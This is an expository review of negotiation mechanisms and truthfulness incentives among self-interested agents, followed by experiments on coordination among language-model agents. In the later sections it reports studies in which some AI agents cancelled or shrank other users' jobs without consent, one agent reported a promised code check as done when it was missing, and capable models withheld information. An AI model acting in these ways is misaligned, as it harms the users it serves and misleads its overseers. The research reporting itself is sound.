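So far, each agent has known the other's goals and what they are worth. If each has to rely on what the other reports, an agent can gain under the product-maximising rule by understating its goal's worth. In the shared-base example, the joint plan costs 8, the goals are worth 3 and 6, and the agents' expected costs are 2.5 and 5.5. If agent 2 claims that its goal is worth only 5, the claimed worths add up to exactly 8, so agent 1's expected cost rises to 3 and agent 2's falls to 5. Agent 2's true gain then rises from 1/2 to 1, and agent 1's falls from 1/2 to 0.

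When a lottery can divide the gain equally, agent 1's expected cost is (T + w1 − w2)/2, where T is the total cost of the joint plan and w1 and w2 are the worths the agents claim. An agent therefore lowers its expected cost by half a unit for each unit it takes off its claimed worth. But if agent 2 claims 4, the worths add up to 7 and there is no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a free-rider problem. Each agent wants the other to bear more of the cost, and if both understate their worth, they may lose a deal that both wanted.

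Understating what a goal is worth can also waste effort. When getting to work is worth 30 minutes to the husband and 25 to the wife, the rule has him drive with probability 0.92. If he claims it is worth only 28 to him, that probability drops to 0.78. He gains a minute on average and she loses 2.4, because she drives more often, and that plan is slower.

### Claiming a cheaper goal

Lying about a goal can have the same effect. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model, both agents declare their goals simultaneously and then bargain as if the declarations were true. The model treats the cost of achieving a goal alone as the goal's worth to the agent, so an agent that declares a low-cost goal also seems unwilling to accept much cost.

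Their example has a black block in slot 1, a white block in slot 2 and a stack of two grey blocks in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the black block on a grey block that stands on the table in slot 2. Agent 2 wants the white block on a grey block that stands on the table in slot 1. Alone, agent 1 would move the white block from slot 2 onto the black one, move a grey block into slot 2, move the white block off the black one and then move the black block, at a cost of 8. Agent 2's cost alone is also 8. Together, they can use the joint plan from the shared-base example with the colours swapped, whose roles cost 2 and 6. An even lottery over the roles gives each agent an expected cost of 4 and a gain of 4.

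Suppose agent 1 claims that it wants the black block on *any* block in slot 2. It could do that alone at a cost of 2 by putting the black block on the white one. It therefore appears to lose from any role that costs more than 2, and the only acceptable deal gives it the lower-cost role with certainty.

| Goal that agent 1 declares | Apparent stand-alone cost | Its expected cost | Its true gain | Agent 2's gain |
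|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Black block on any block in slot 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Slot 3 empty and nothing on the black block | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The looser goal in the second row is a safe lie because the only arrangement that satisfies both declared goals is the one agent 1 actually wants. Agent 2 needs the white block in slot 1, which leaves only a grey block to go under the black one.

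The lie in the last row makes the bargain look fair, because each agent appears to gain 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein say that it forces the agents into the same deal, but the declared goals also allow the agents to put the second grey block on top of the white one and leave the black block by itself in slot 2, again for a total of 8. If they chose that plan, agent 1 would incur a cost of 2 and miss its goal. Agent 1 can't tell which lie is safe unless it knows what agent 2 wants.

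In task oriented domains, no other agent will do a hidden task by accident. A parent in the school carpool who leaves a child off the list to get a smaller share of the driving still has to take that child to school. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give this as the main reason hiding tasks doesn't help an agent in *subadditive* domains, where doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. In the blocks world, by contrast, agent 2 can satisfy agent 1's true goal without knowing about it.

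In their paper on task oriented domains, Zlotkin and Rosenschein report that an agent in a subadditive domain often benefits from claiming a made-up task, or decoy, even if it doesn't know all of the other agent's tasks. They find one setting in which no lie helps: an extra task never adds more work to a longer list than to a shorter one contained in it, and the agents agree on a lottery in which one of them does everything. For state oriented domains with private goals, they found no rules that give agents a compelling reason to be honest.

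A decoy can also help an agent whose goal conflicts with the other's. In the earlier example, the agents each want a different stack reversed, so they toss a coin and work together on the winner's goal. If each goal is worth 8, which is what it would cost to achieve alone, each agent gains 2. Agent 1 can claim that it would also accept another arrangement, which it could build alone for 6. The agents never build that arrangement, because reversing the stack together costs only 4. But agent 1 now appears to gain less from winning, so the odds shift in its favour to compensate.

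Zlotkin and Rosenschein calculate that agent 1 then wins with probability 4/7, which equalises the apparent gains and gives agent 1 a true gain of 2.57. A probability of 13/24 maximises the product of the gains and gives agent 1 a true gain of 2.33, so agent 1 benefits from the lie under either calculation. Their earlier paper, *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991), also found lies that benefit the liar in the blocks world and examined how cooperative, compromise and conflict encounters affect them.

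### Known goals and private limits

Sometimes an agent's goal is obvious and only its limit is private. Two drivers who meet at opposite ends of a narrow bridge know that both want to cross, but not how long the other is willing to wait. For such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have both agents declare a worth at the same moment. What happens next depends on whether each declared worth covers the agent's stand-alone cost, which both agents know:

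| Declared worths | Strict mechanism | Tolerant mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both cover the stand-alone cost | The agents bargain as if the declarations were true | The same |
| Only one does | That agent makes a final offer or acts alone | The same |
| Neither does | Nobody acts | The agents bargain as if the declarations were true |

They then look for the lowest worth that an agent can safely declare. If at least one agent gains from the other's presence, each declares

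min(w, max(c, m)),

where w is its true worth, c is its stand-alone cost and m is the cost of the cheaper role in the cheapest joint plan. Declaring c is enough to meet the sum condition when both agents gain, and m is the least that meets the min condition. No agent declares more than its true worth.

If both agents would rather be alone, they have a coordination overhead to cover, and each offers to bear half of it:

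min(w, c + (T − c1 − c2)/2).

Each agent knows which formula to use, because the stand-alone costs are public.

In the example with two stand-alone costs of 8 and roles that cost 2 and 6, suppose each goal is truly worth 10. Both agents declare a worth of 8, and each has an expected cost of 4. Neither has a reason to declare less, because that would give the other agent the right to make a final offer.

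If each goal is worth only 6, both agents declare 6, which is less than the stand-alone cost. Under the strict mechanism neither agent acts, although each could have gained 2 by working with the other. The tolerant mechanism allows this deal, but it gives the agents a reason to declare less. If agent 1 declares 6, agent 2 can declare 2. The total of 8 just covers the plan, so agent 2 gets the role with the lower cost and gains 4, while agent 1 gains nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein think agents may rarely try this, because they seldom know enough about each other. If agent 1's goal were worth 5, agent 2's declaration of 2 would end the talks without a deal.

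Equal concessions can fail under both mechanisms. In the shared-base example, each agent following the formula declares 4 or its true worth, whichever is lower. With true worths of 3 and 6, the agents declare 3 and 4, for a total of 7. This is one short of the plan's cost, so they lose a deal that their true worths would have covered. Agent 2 could have saved the deal by declaring 5 and still gained 1, but it could not have known that agent 1 could declare no more than 3.

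Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that allowing deals with a coin toss for the goal would remove this failure. It would in this example, where a fair toss gives agent 1 an expected gain of 1/2 × (3 − 2) = 1/2 and agent 2 an expected gain of 1/2 × (6 − 2) = 2. The lost deal would have given each agent 1/2 if both had been honest. The toss is fair whatever the worths are, so the agents have no reason to misstate them to improve their odds.

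Across the nine cases that Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyse, six are both efficient and stable under either mechanism. Here, *efficient* means that the outcome wastes no possible gain, and *stable* means that neither agent would do better with a different declaration if the other kept to its own. The other three are:

| Case | Strict mechanism | Tolerant mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain from each other's presence, but neither would pursue its goal alone | Stable, not efficient | Efficient, not stable |
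| One gains, and the other can't afford even the cheaper role | Stable, not efficient | Stable, not efficient |
| Both would rather be alone, and one can't afford an equal concession | Neither | Neither |

In most cases, these mechanisms keep an agent's understatement from preventing a deal, but they don't make agents honest. An agent whose goal is worth 10 still declares 8.

### Paying agents to tell the truth

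If agents can be paid, a designer can set the payments so that each agent does best by being honest. The standard method is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*. *Cost-Optimal Planning by Self-Interested Agents* (Nissim and Brafman, 2013) applies it to joint planning. The agents, like contractors on a building site, work towards one goal on someone else's behalf, and each privately knows what its own actions cost. An agent may therefore be tempted to overstate its costs to collect a higher fee.

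A trusted centre collects the reported costs and finds the cheapest plan. It then finds the cheapest plan without agent 1, the cheapest plan without agent 2, and so on. It pays each agent the amount by which that agent's presence lowers the others' costs:

payment to agent i = (the others' cost in the best plan without i) − (the others' cost in the best plan).

Suppose two couriers have to deliver two parcels, and their costs are:

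| | Parcel A | Parcel B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 4 |

In the cheapest plan, agent 1 delivers A at a cost of 3 and agent 2 delivers B at a cost of 4, for a total of 7. Without agent 1, agent 2 would deliver both for 10, so agent 1 receives 10 − 4 = 6 and gains 3. Without agent 2, agent 1 would deliver both for 9, so agent 2 receives 9 − 3 = 6 and gains 2.

If agent 1 claims that parcel A costs it 5, neither the plan nor agent 1's payment changes. If it claims 7, agent 2 gets both parcels and agent 1 loses its gain of 3. Misreporting doesn't help an agent because its payment minus its own cost equals the total cost of the best plan without it, minus the true total cost of the chosen plan. The agent can't influence the first total, and the centre minimises the second when the agent reports honestly.

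In a worked example in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Distributed and Multi-Agent Planning* (2013), two agents each receive 5 for work that costs them 3, while a third agent, whom the plan doesn't need, receives nothing. The person who benefits from the plan funds the payments, and in this example pays 12 for work that costs 7. No agent loses by taking part, so the whole burden falls on the payer.

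The payments can be very large, and they are infinite for any agent without whom no plan exists. Nissim and Brafman therefore assume that no agent is indispensable. This assumption excludes the couple, since no one else can get the husband to his office for him. Nissim and Brafman recommend the mechanism where several suppliers have similar costs, or where the best plan is worth far more than the extra payments, as with a road that a town needs quickly.

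They also assume that the agents don't collude. Each courier's payment depends on what the other would charge for both parcels. If agent 1 claims that parcel B costs it 8 and agent 2 claims that parcel A costs it 9, the plan doesn't change, but agent 2 receives 8 and agent 1 receives 9. Each lie raises only the other agent's payment, and together they raise the total bill from 12 to 17.

Nissim and Brafman also describe a version without a central planner, in which the agents search for the plans together and keep their internal actions private. A trusted bank still makes the payments. To stop an agent from tampering with the search for the best plan without it, the others ignore its messages during that search. An agent then does best by being honest only if the others also follow the procedure. In their tests, computing the plan and payments centrally usually took little longer than computing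 only the plan, though one problem took about 16 times as long. The version without a central planner was typically about four times slower than the central one.

### Charging agents for the trouble they cause

When agents pursue goals of their own, the same mechanism usually charges them instead of paying them. Each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. If only one spouse can use a car, and the husband would gain 2 minutes from having it and the wife 5, the mechanism gives her the car and charges her 2, the gain he misses. If she claimed a gain below 2, she would lose the car, and any claim above 2 would leave her charge unchanged.

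If the husband received the charge, he would have a reason to overstate his gain, because a claim of 4.9 would bring him 4.9. If the charge leaves the household, the couple's combined gain is 5 − 2 = 3, less than the 3.5 they expect from a fair coin toss for the car. Zlotkin and Rosenschein raise this objection to the *Clarke tax*, a payment of this kind that an earlier project used to reach agreement among agents. The tax needs this waste to be stable, and they prefer bargaining rules that avoid it.

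The waste may be small when agents seldom get in each other's way. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes charges for agents that share a map, such as delivery drones, when only each agent knows what arriving is worth to it and what each step costs it. In a test with 1,810 agents on a small map, nearly all the charges were zero or very small.

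Computing the best routes for that many agents would take too long. If the program finds only a fairly good plan, the usual charges can fail to keep agents honest, because an agent might lie to steer the search towards a better one. Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by choosing the best plan from a fixed list that the agents' reports can't alter. One of their methods draws random rankings of the agents (100, for example), plans routes in the order of each ranking, and picks the plan with the highest total reported gain. It computes each agent's charge without further planning, by finding the plan in the same list that would have been best for everyone else.

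No agent ends up worse off by taking part than by staying at home. An agent may stay put if its route would cost more than arriving is worth, so its gain before the charge is never negative. The program picks the plan with the highest total gain, and that total is at least as high as the other agents' combined gain under any plan on the list. The charge therefore never exceeds the agent's own gain. An agent can still travel further than it would alone and also pay a charge.

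### A fair route-finding mechanism that doesn't add up

A plan with a high total gain can still leave agents with very different gains. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026) therefore describes a program that considers only plans passing fairness tests, such as a limit on how far the agents' gains may differ, and picks the one with the highest total reported gain. The value of arriving is public, and only the cost of a step is private. For every step of its route, each agent pays a fixed rate, equal to the reported step cost at which its route would change, given the others' reports.

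Anand and colleagues state as a theorem, without proof, that honesty is always an agent's best policy and that no agent loses by taking part. The second claim is true by definition, because they define an agent's utility as the value of arriving minus the cost of travel and the payment, or zero if that is negative.

For example, suppose two plans pass the fairness tests. In the first, agent 1 takes 5 steps and agent 2 takes 4. In the second, the numbers are reversed. A step truly costs agent 1 one unit and agent 2 two units. If both agents report honestly, the first plan costs 13 and the second costs 14, so agent 1 takes the longer route. Its route would change if it reported a step cost above 2, so it pays 2 per step.

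| Agent 1 reports a step cost of | Steps | Travel cost | Payment | True result if arriving is worth 12 | True result if arriving is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 5 | 5 | 10 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If arriving is worth 12, the honest agent loses 3, but the formula gives 0. A floor of 0 would be accurate if the agent could stay at home without paying, as in Friedrich and colleagues' model, but this mechanism assigns every agent a route and a payment.

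The example also contradicts the claim about honesty. Agent 1 pays 2 per step whatever it reports, because the rate depends only on the others' reports. But by exaggerating its step cost, it can get a shorter route, which reduces both its travel cost and its payment. If arriving is worth 20, the lie raises its payoff from 5 to 8.

The fairness tests give agents another way to manipulate the outcome. Because the tests measure gains from the reported step costs, an agent's report can change which plans remain on the list, and Friedrich and colleagues' argument for honesty assumes that it can't. Anand and colleagues' experiments measure how often and how quickly their two search methods find fair routes, but don't test the payments.

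## What experiments with language-model agents show

Every mechanism described so far assumes that agents can find a joint plan, agree on it and carry it out. Language-model agents usually have to do this by exchanging ordinary messages while each works on its own part. Experiments mostly measure how much of a task the agents complete, so coordination overhead appears as a lower score instead of extra minutes or moves.

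The meaning of a low score depends on the baseline. Many experiments compare a team with one agent that does everyone's work, which amounts to a central planner. The couple's lift passes this test but fails the one against the stand-alone baseline.

### Agents that serve different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies situations where each agent serves a different user and the users share something that can't satisfy them all. The experiments covered 77 scenarios and five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

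In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. For example, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the allowance is 100 million. Each user tells their own agent about deadlines and the consequences of missing them. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of what the best possible schedule would achieve:

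| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped the teams a great deal, but they still scored less than half as much as the single agent. Teams of eight and sixteen also did worse than a control in which one agent served one user with no rivals.

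Most agents in the larger teams took no action. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. Teams of different sizes faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Some agents raised the group's total at another user's expense. Agents that used GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but the user whose job disappeared bore the loss. A higher total therefore doesn't show that the outcome was individually rational. (Another language model judged whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against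 human ones.)

Teams did better when one agent decided whose jobs came first. Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved Claude teams of every size, even if the lead could only give advice. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the single agent.

A lead isn't always necessary. In another setting, four agents each had to get a correction into a software release, and there wasn't time to test all four. Each agent knew how much its own user's correction mattered, but not how it ranked against the others. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the value of the best plan, compared with 92% for a single agent. With a lead, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last correction, the teams reached 97%. Teams that knew the order but had no lead did about as well.

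Messages and leads didn't help everywhere. At a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each caller's agent had to book an urgent appointment and find a new time for the patient it displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them, and the agents could read shared patient notes either way. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, 80% of the Opus 5 teams' failures were cases where some agent had all the facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked a later day instead of displacing a routine patient. New instructions, including a rule to offer only same-day visits, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent succeeded in 84.3% of cases, but it didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that teams are better.

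The last setting tested whether agents respected one user's request when they placed a group order or booking, such as a request for only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In 94–99% of the completed team runs, a message with the request went to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47–67% had that agent received it in its working context by then. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with different changes:

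| Change | Opus 5 runs that then honoured the request | Sonnet 5 runs that then honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its waiting messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Here the agents had already sent the necessary information, so a lead agent added nothing. The system only had to make sure the information arrived before the decision.

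### Two programmers on one codebase

The best-known experiments concern programming. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CooperBench*, a set of 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task has two features, such as a new way to edit images and a way to back them up. Each agent sees the description of only its own feature and works on a separate copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time and may take up to 100 actions each. A program then merges their changes, and the task succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

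The researchers wrote and tested a joint solution for each group of features, so none of the tasks is the kind of conflict encounter in which no state satisfies both goals. But the features touch the same code, and in 77.3% of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict when simply combined.

The headline result was that pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The detailed counts give the following figures. The last column shows how much of the single agent's success the pair kept, after adjusting for differences in task difficulty:

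| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 0.68 |

The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

The single agent in this comparison is a central planner, so its result doesn't show how often each agent would succeed with its stand-alone plan of building one feature without a partner. If each agent could build its feature half the time, independently of the other, both would succeed 25% of the time even if they never got in each other's way. A 25% success rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a coordination problem.

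In their revised abstract, Khatua and colleagues report that even the best models, working in pairs, failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature alone. Agents don't always repeat a success, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with the partner. But dividing the work didn't make the tasks impossible, since pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents.

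In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if every agent adds another part that has to work. If each agent succeeds independently 82.8% of the time, which would produce the 68.6% measured for two, then three agents should all succeed 56.8% of the time and four 47.1%. The measured rates are well below that, so on this assumption the agents interfered more as their number grew.

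### What messages achieved

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. The messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. An ordinary merge was enough in 13.9% of tasks when GPT-5 agents couldn't send messages and in 20.4% when they could. After the evaluation tried two methods for repairing failed merges, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The messages seem mainly to have prevented conflicts that these methods could repair anyway.

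When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. The difference held at seven of eight levels of difficulty. The researchers didn't assign agents to plan early, though, so runs with early plans may have differed in other ways. Agents also referred to the code more exactly in runs without conflicts, mentioning line numbers 32.6 times on average, compared with 22.5 times in runs with conflicts.

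Agents that agree on which lines each will edit also have to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use, and the task failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent knows its partner's plan but doesn't take it into account | 42% | Two agents announce their edits to related code, and one carries on as if the other's code won't exist |
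| An agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it finished, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
| The agents fail to exchange what they need to know | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

In most of these failures, the relevant message had reached the other agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar case. One agent warned its partner that adding a complete section of code, including the first agent's part, would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did.

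An agent that leaves out a promised check gains nothing, because its own task fails too, whereas the loser of a coin toss in the earlier examples saves effort by not helping. Punishments and stable plans work by removing the temptation to cheat, so they wouldn't address these broken promises.

Agents can, however, make promises that a partner can rely on. They were free to redivide the two features as they liked, and in a few successful runs they did this well:

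- They agreed who would do what, and both confirmed it.
- They reserved particular files or ranges of lines for each agent.
- One agent set out complete alternative divisions of the work, and the other picked one.

The last method gives the partner a simple choice, much as a list of joint plans would in the theory. Such exchanges were rare, and Khatua and colleagues found that rewording the agents' instructions helped only slightly.

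### A lead, or one agent after another

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since had several successors. CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, repeated nearly all the tasks with GPT-5.5 and tried other ways to organise the pair:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal agents who can fetch each other's code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
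| A lead and a member with shared notes and a task list | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Two agents can thus do better than one if one of them takes charge of combining the work. But the member builds its feature and stops after about 2 minutes 12 seconds, while the lead works for another 2 minutes 12 seconds to merge the parts, test them and finish the task list. If their features take about equally long to build, the lead does nearly all of the extra work, as the driver does in the couple's case. Together the agents work for about 6.5 minutes, whereas one agent needs less than 4 for both features.

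When equal agents could fetch each other's code, they failed in a new way. In 32% of pairs, the agents copied from each other until both had identical changes and only one feature was left.

Shared notes mattered more than formal procedures. In a sample of about 50 tasks, the team passed 62%, compared with 33% without the shared notes and 42% without the task list. Removing a formal protocol for requests and replies did not lower the pass rate. On a similar sample, CooperBench (2026) found that agents that could only send messages passed 27% of tasks, compared with 51% for a single agent.

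The agents can also work one after the other. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes tests on 14 tasks with especially entangled features. When the agents worked in sequence, the most common failure was that the second agent broke the first agent's feature while adding its own, which is a deleted-condition interaction. To prevent this, the first agent wrote a short test of its feature, and the second agent had to keep the code passing it.

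| Arrangement | Tasks passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 5 |
| One agent after the other | 5 |
| One after the other, with the first agent's test | 8 |
| Both at once, on separate parts | 2 |
| Both at once, with tests and repair | 3 |

The test lets the second agent check whether it has broken its partner's work, rather than only promise not to. All three additional successes came on tasks where the second agent had previously broken the first feature. On another 14 tasks without that problem, adding the test lowered the number of successes from 9 to 8. The samples are small and each arrangement ran only once or a few times, so the finding about this kind of failure is more reliable than the exact ranking.

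### When neither agent has the whole picture

Coding tasks mix coordination with the difficulty of the programming itself. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using small mazes that one agent can usually solve. In the main test, two copies of a model each see a map with half the cells hidden, and both have to agree on every move. In one control, a single agent gets the full map, and in the other, a single agent gets both incomplete maps. The second control shows how much of a loss comes from combining two maps and how much from having a partner.

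About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse with two incomplete maps than with one full map. Almost all did even worse when they worked with a copy of themselves. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent wrote positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are written the same way in both systems, so the agents had no immediate sign of the error. They then disagreed about which cells were walls.

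Having a stronger model take the first few turns before a weaker one took over removed much of the loss. Those early turns may establish a shared way of describing the maze that the weaker model can keep using.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. Its "tax" is the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of two copies with half the information each. Neither agent can solve the puzzle from its own half, so there is no stand-alone plan to compare against, and the tax instead measures how far the pair falls short of a central planner. The weakest models lost about half their score, and stronger models lost less. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles and the least on puzzles that involve making choices to satisfy a set of constraints.

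They traced the failures to agents making claims that neither half of the information supported, not asking for missing facts, answering without combining both halves, and accepting a partner's answer without recalculating it. Instructions that addressed all four problems recovered a substantial part of the loss. This suggests that the agents could often have solved the puzzle together without any improvement in their reasoning.

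In the experiments by Sinishaw and colleagues, robots settled disputes over goals without negotiating. Each robot saw the whole grid, knew every distance and knew that the others used copies of the same model. Neither the maze solvers nor the programmers had this much in common. The results still depended on the model. Two Llama models agreed at the first attempt on only 71% and 61% of the disputes, and they needed a random draw for 9% and 16%. Across all seven models, 9 runs never finished with this method, compared with 37 under the lowest-number rule.

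### Help that costs nothing

In the cases so far, agents had trouble coordinating even when they tried. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents help when they neither gain nor lose by it. The agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* separates unwillingness from inability by automating one side of the communication. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing from it. An explicit procedure roughly doubled the scores of models that had trouble doing the task, and a small reward for sharing helped the models that withheld information. The reward works like a side payment to an indifferent agent.

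Stronger models therefore don't always coordinate better. They did in the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, where a pair mostly has to exchange and combine facts. But in the CooperBench tasks, MiniMax-M2 kept the smallest share of its solo success when working with another agent, although it was a better programmer than either Qwen model. This may be partly because a model that can barely build the features alone has little success to lose.

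### When extra agents pay off

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent had to itself. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis that splits into separate parts to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before.

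A single agent's performance was the best predictor of whether a team would help. When one agent alone succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding others tended to lower the score, because there was less room to improve and coordinating still took effort. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, errors grew by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked the results.

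The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that in 94% of new configurations on two programming benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law.

The GPT-5.5 results on CooperBench seem to break the rule. One agent passed 56% of the tasks, which is above the threshold, yet a team of a lead and a member passed 61%. The pair may have done better because it had a larger token budget. Pass rates don't measure token use, and in the programming runs of *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), two teams that passed the same tests could differ severalfold in messages, file activity and tokens. CooperBench has no token counts for its main runs, so we can't tell from its results whether one agent with the pair's combined budget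 would have done as well.
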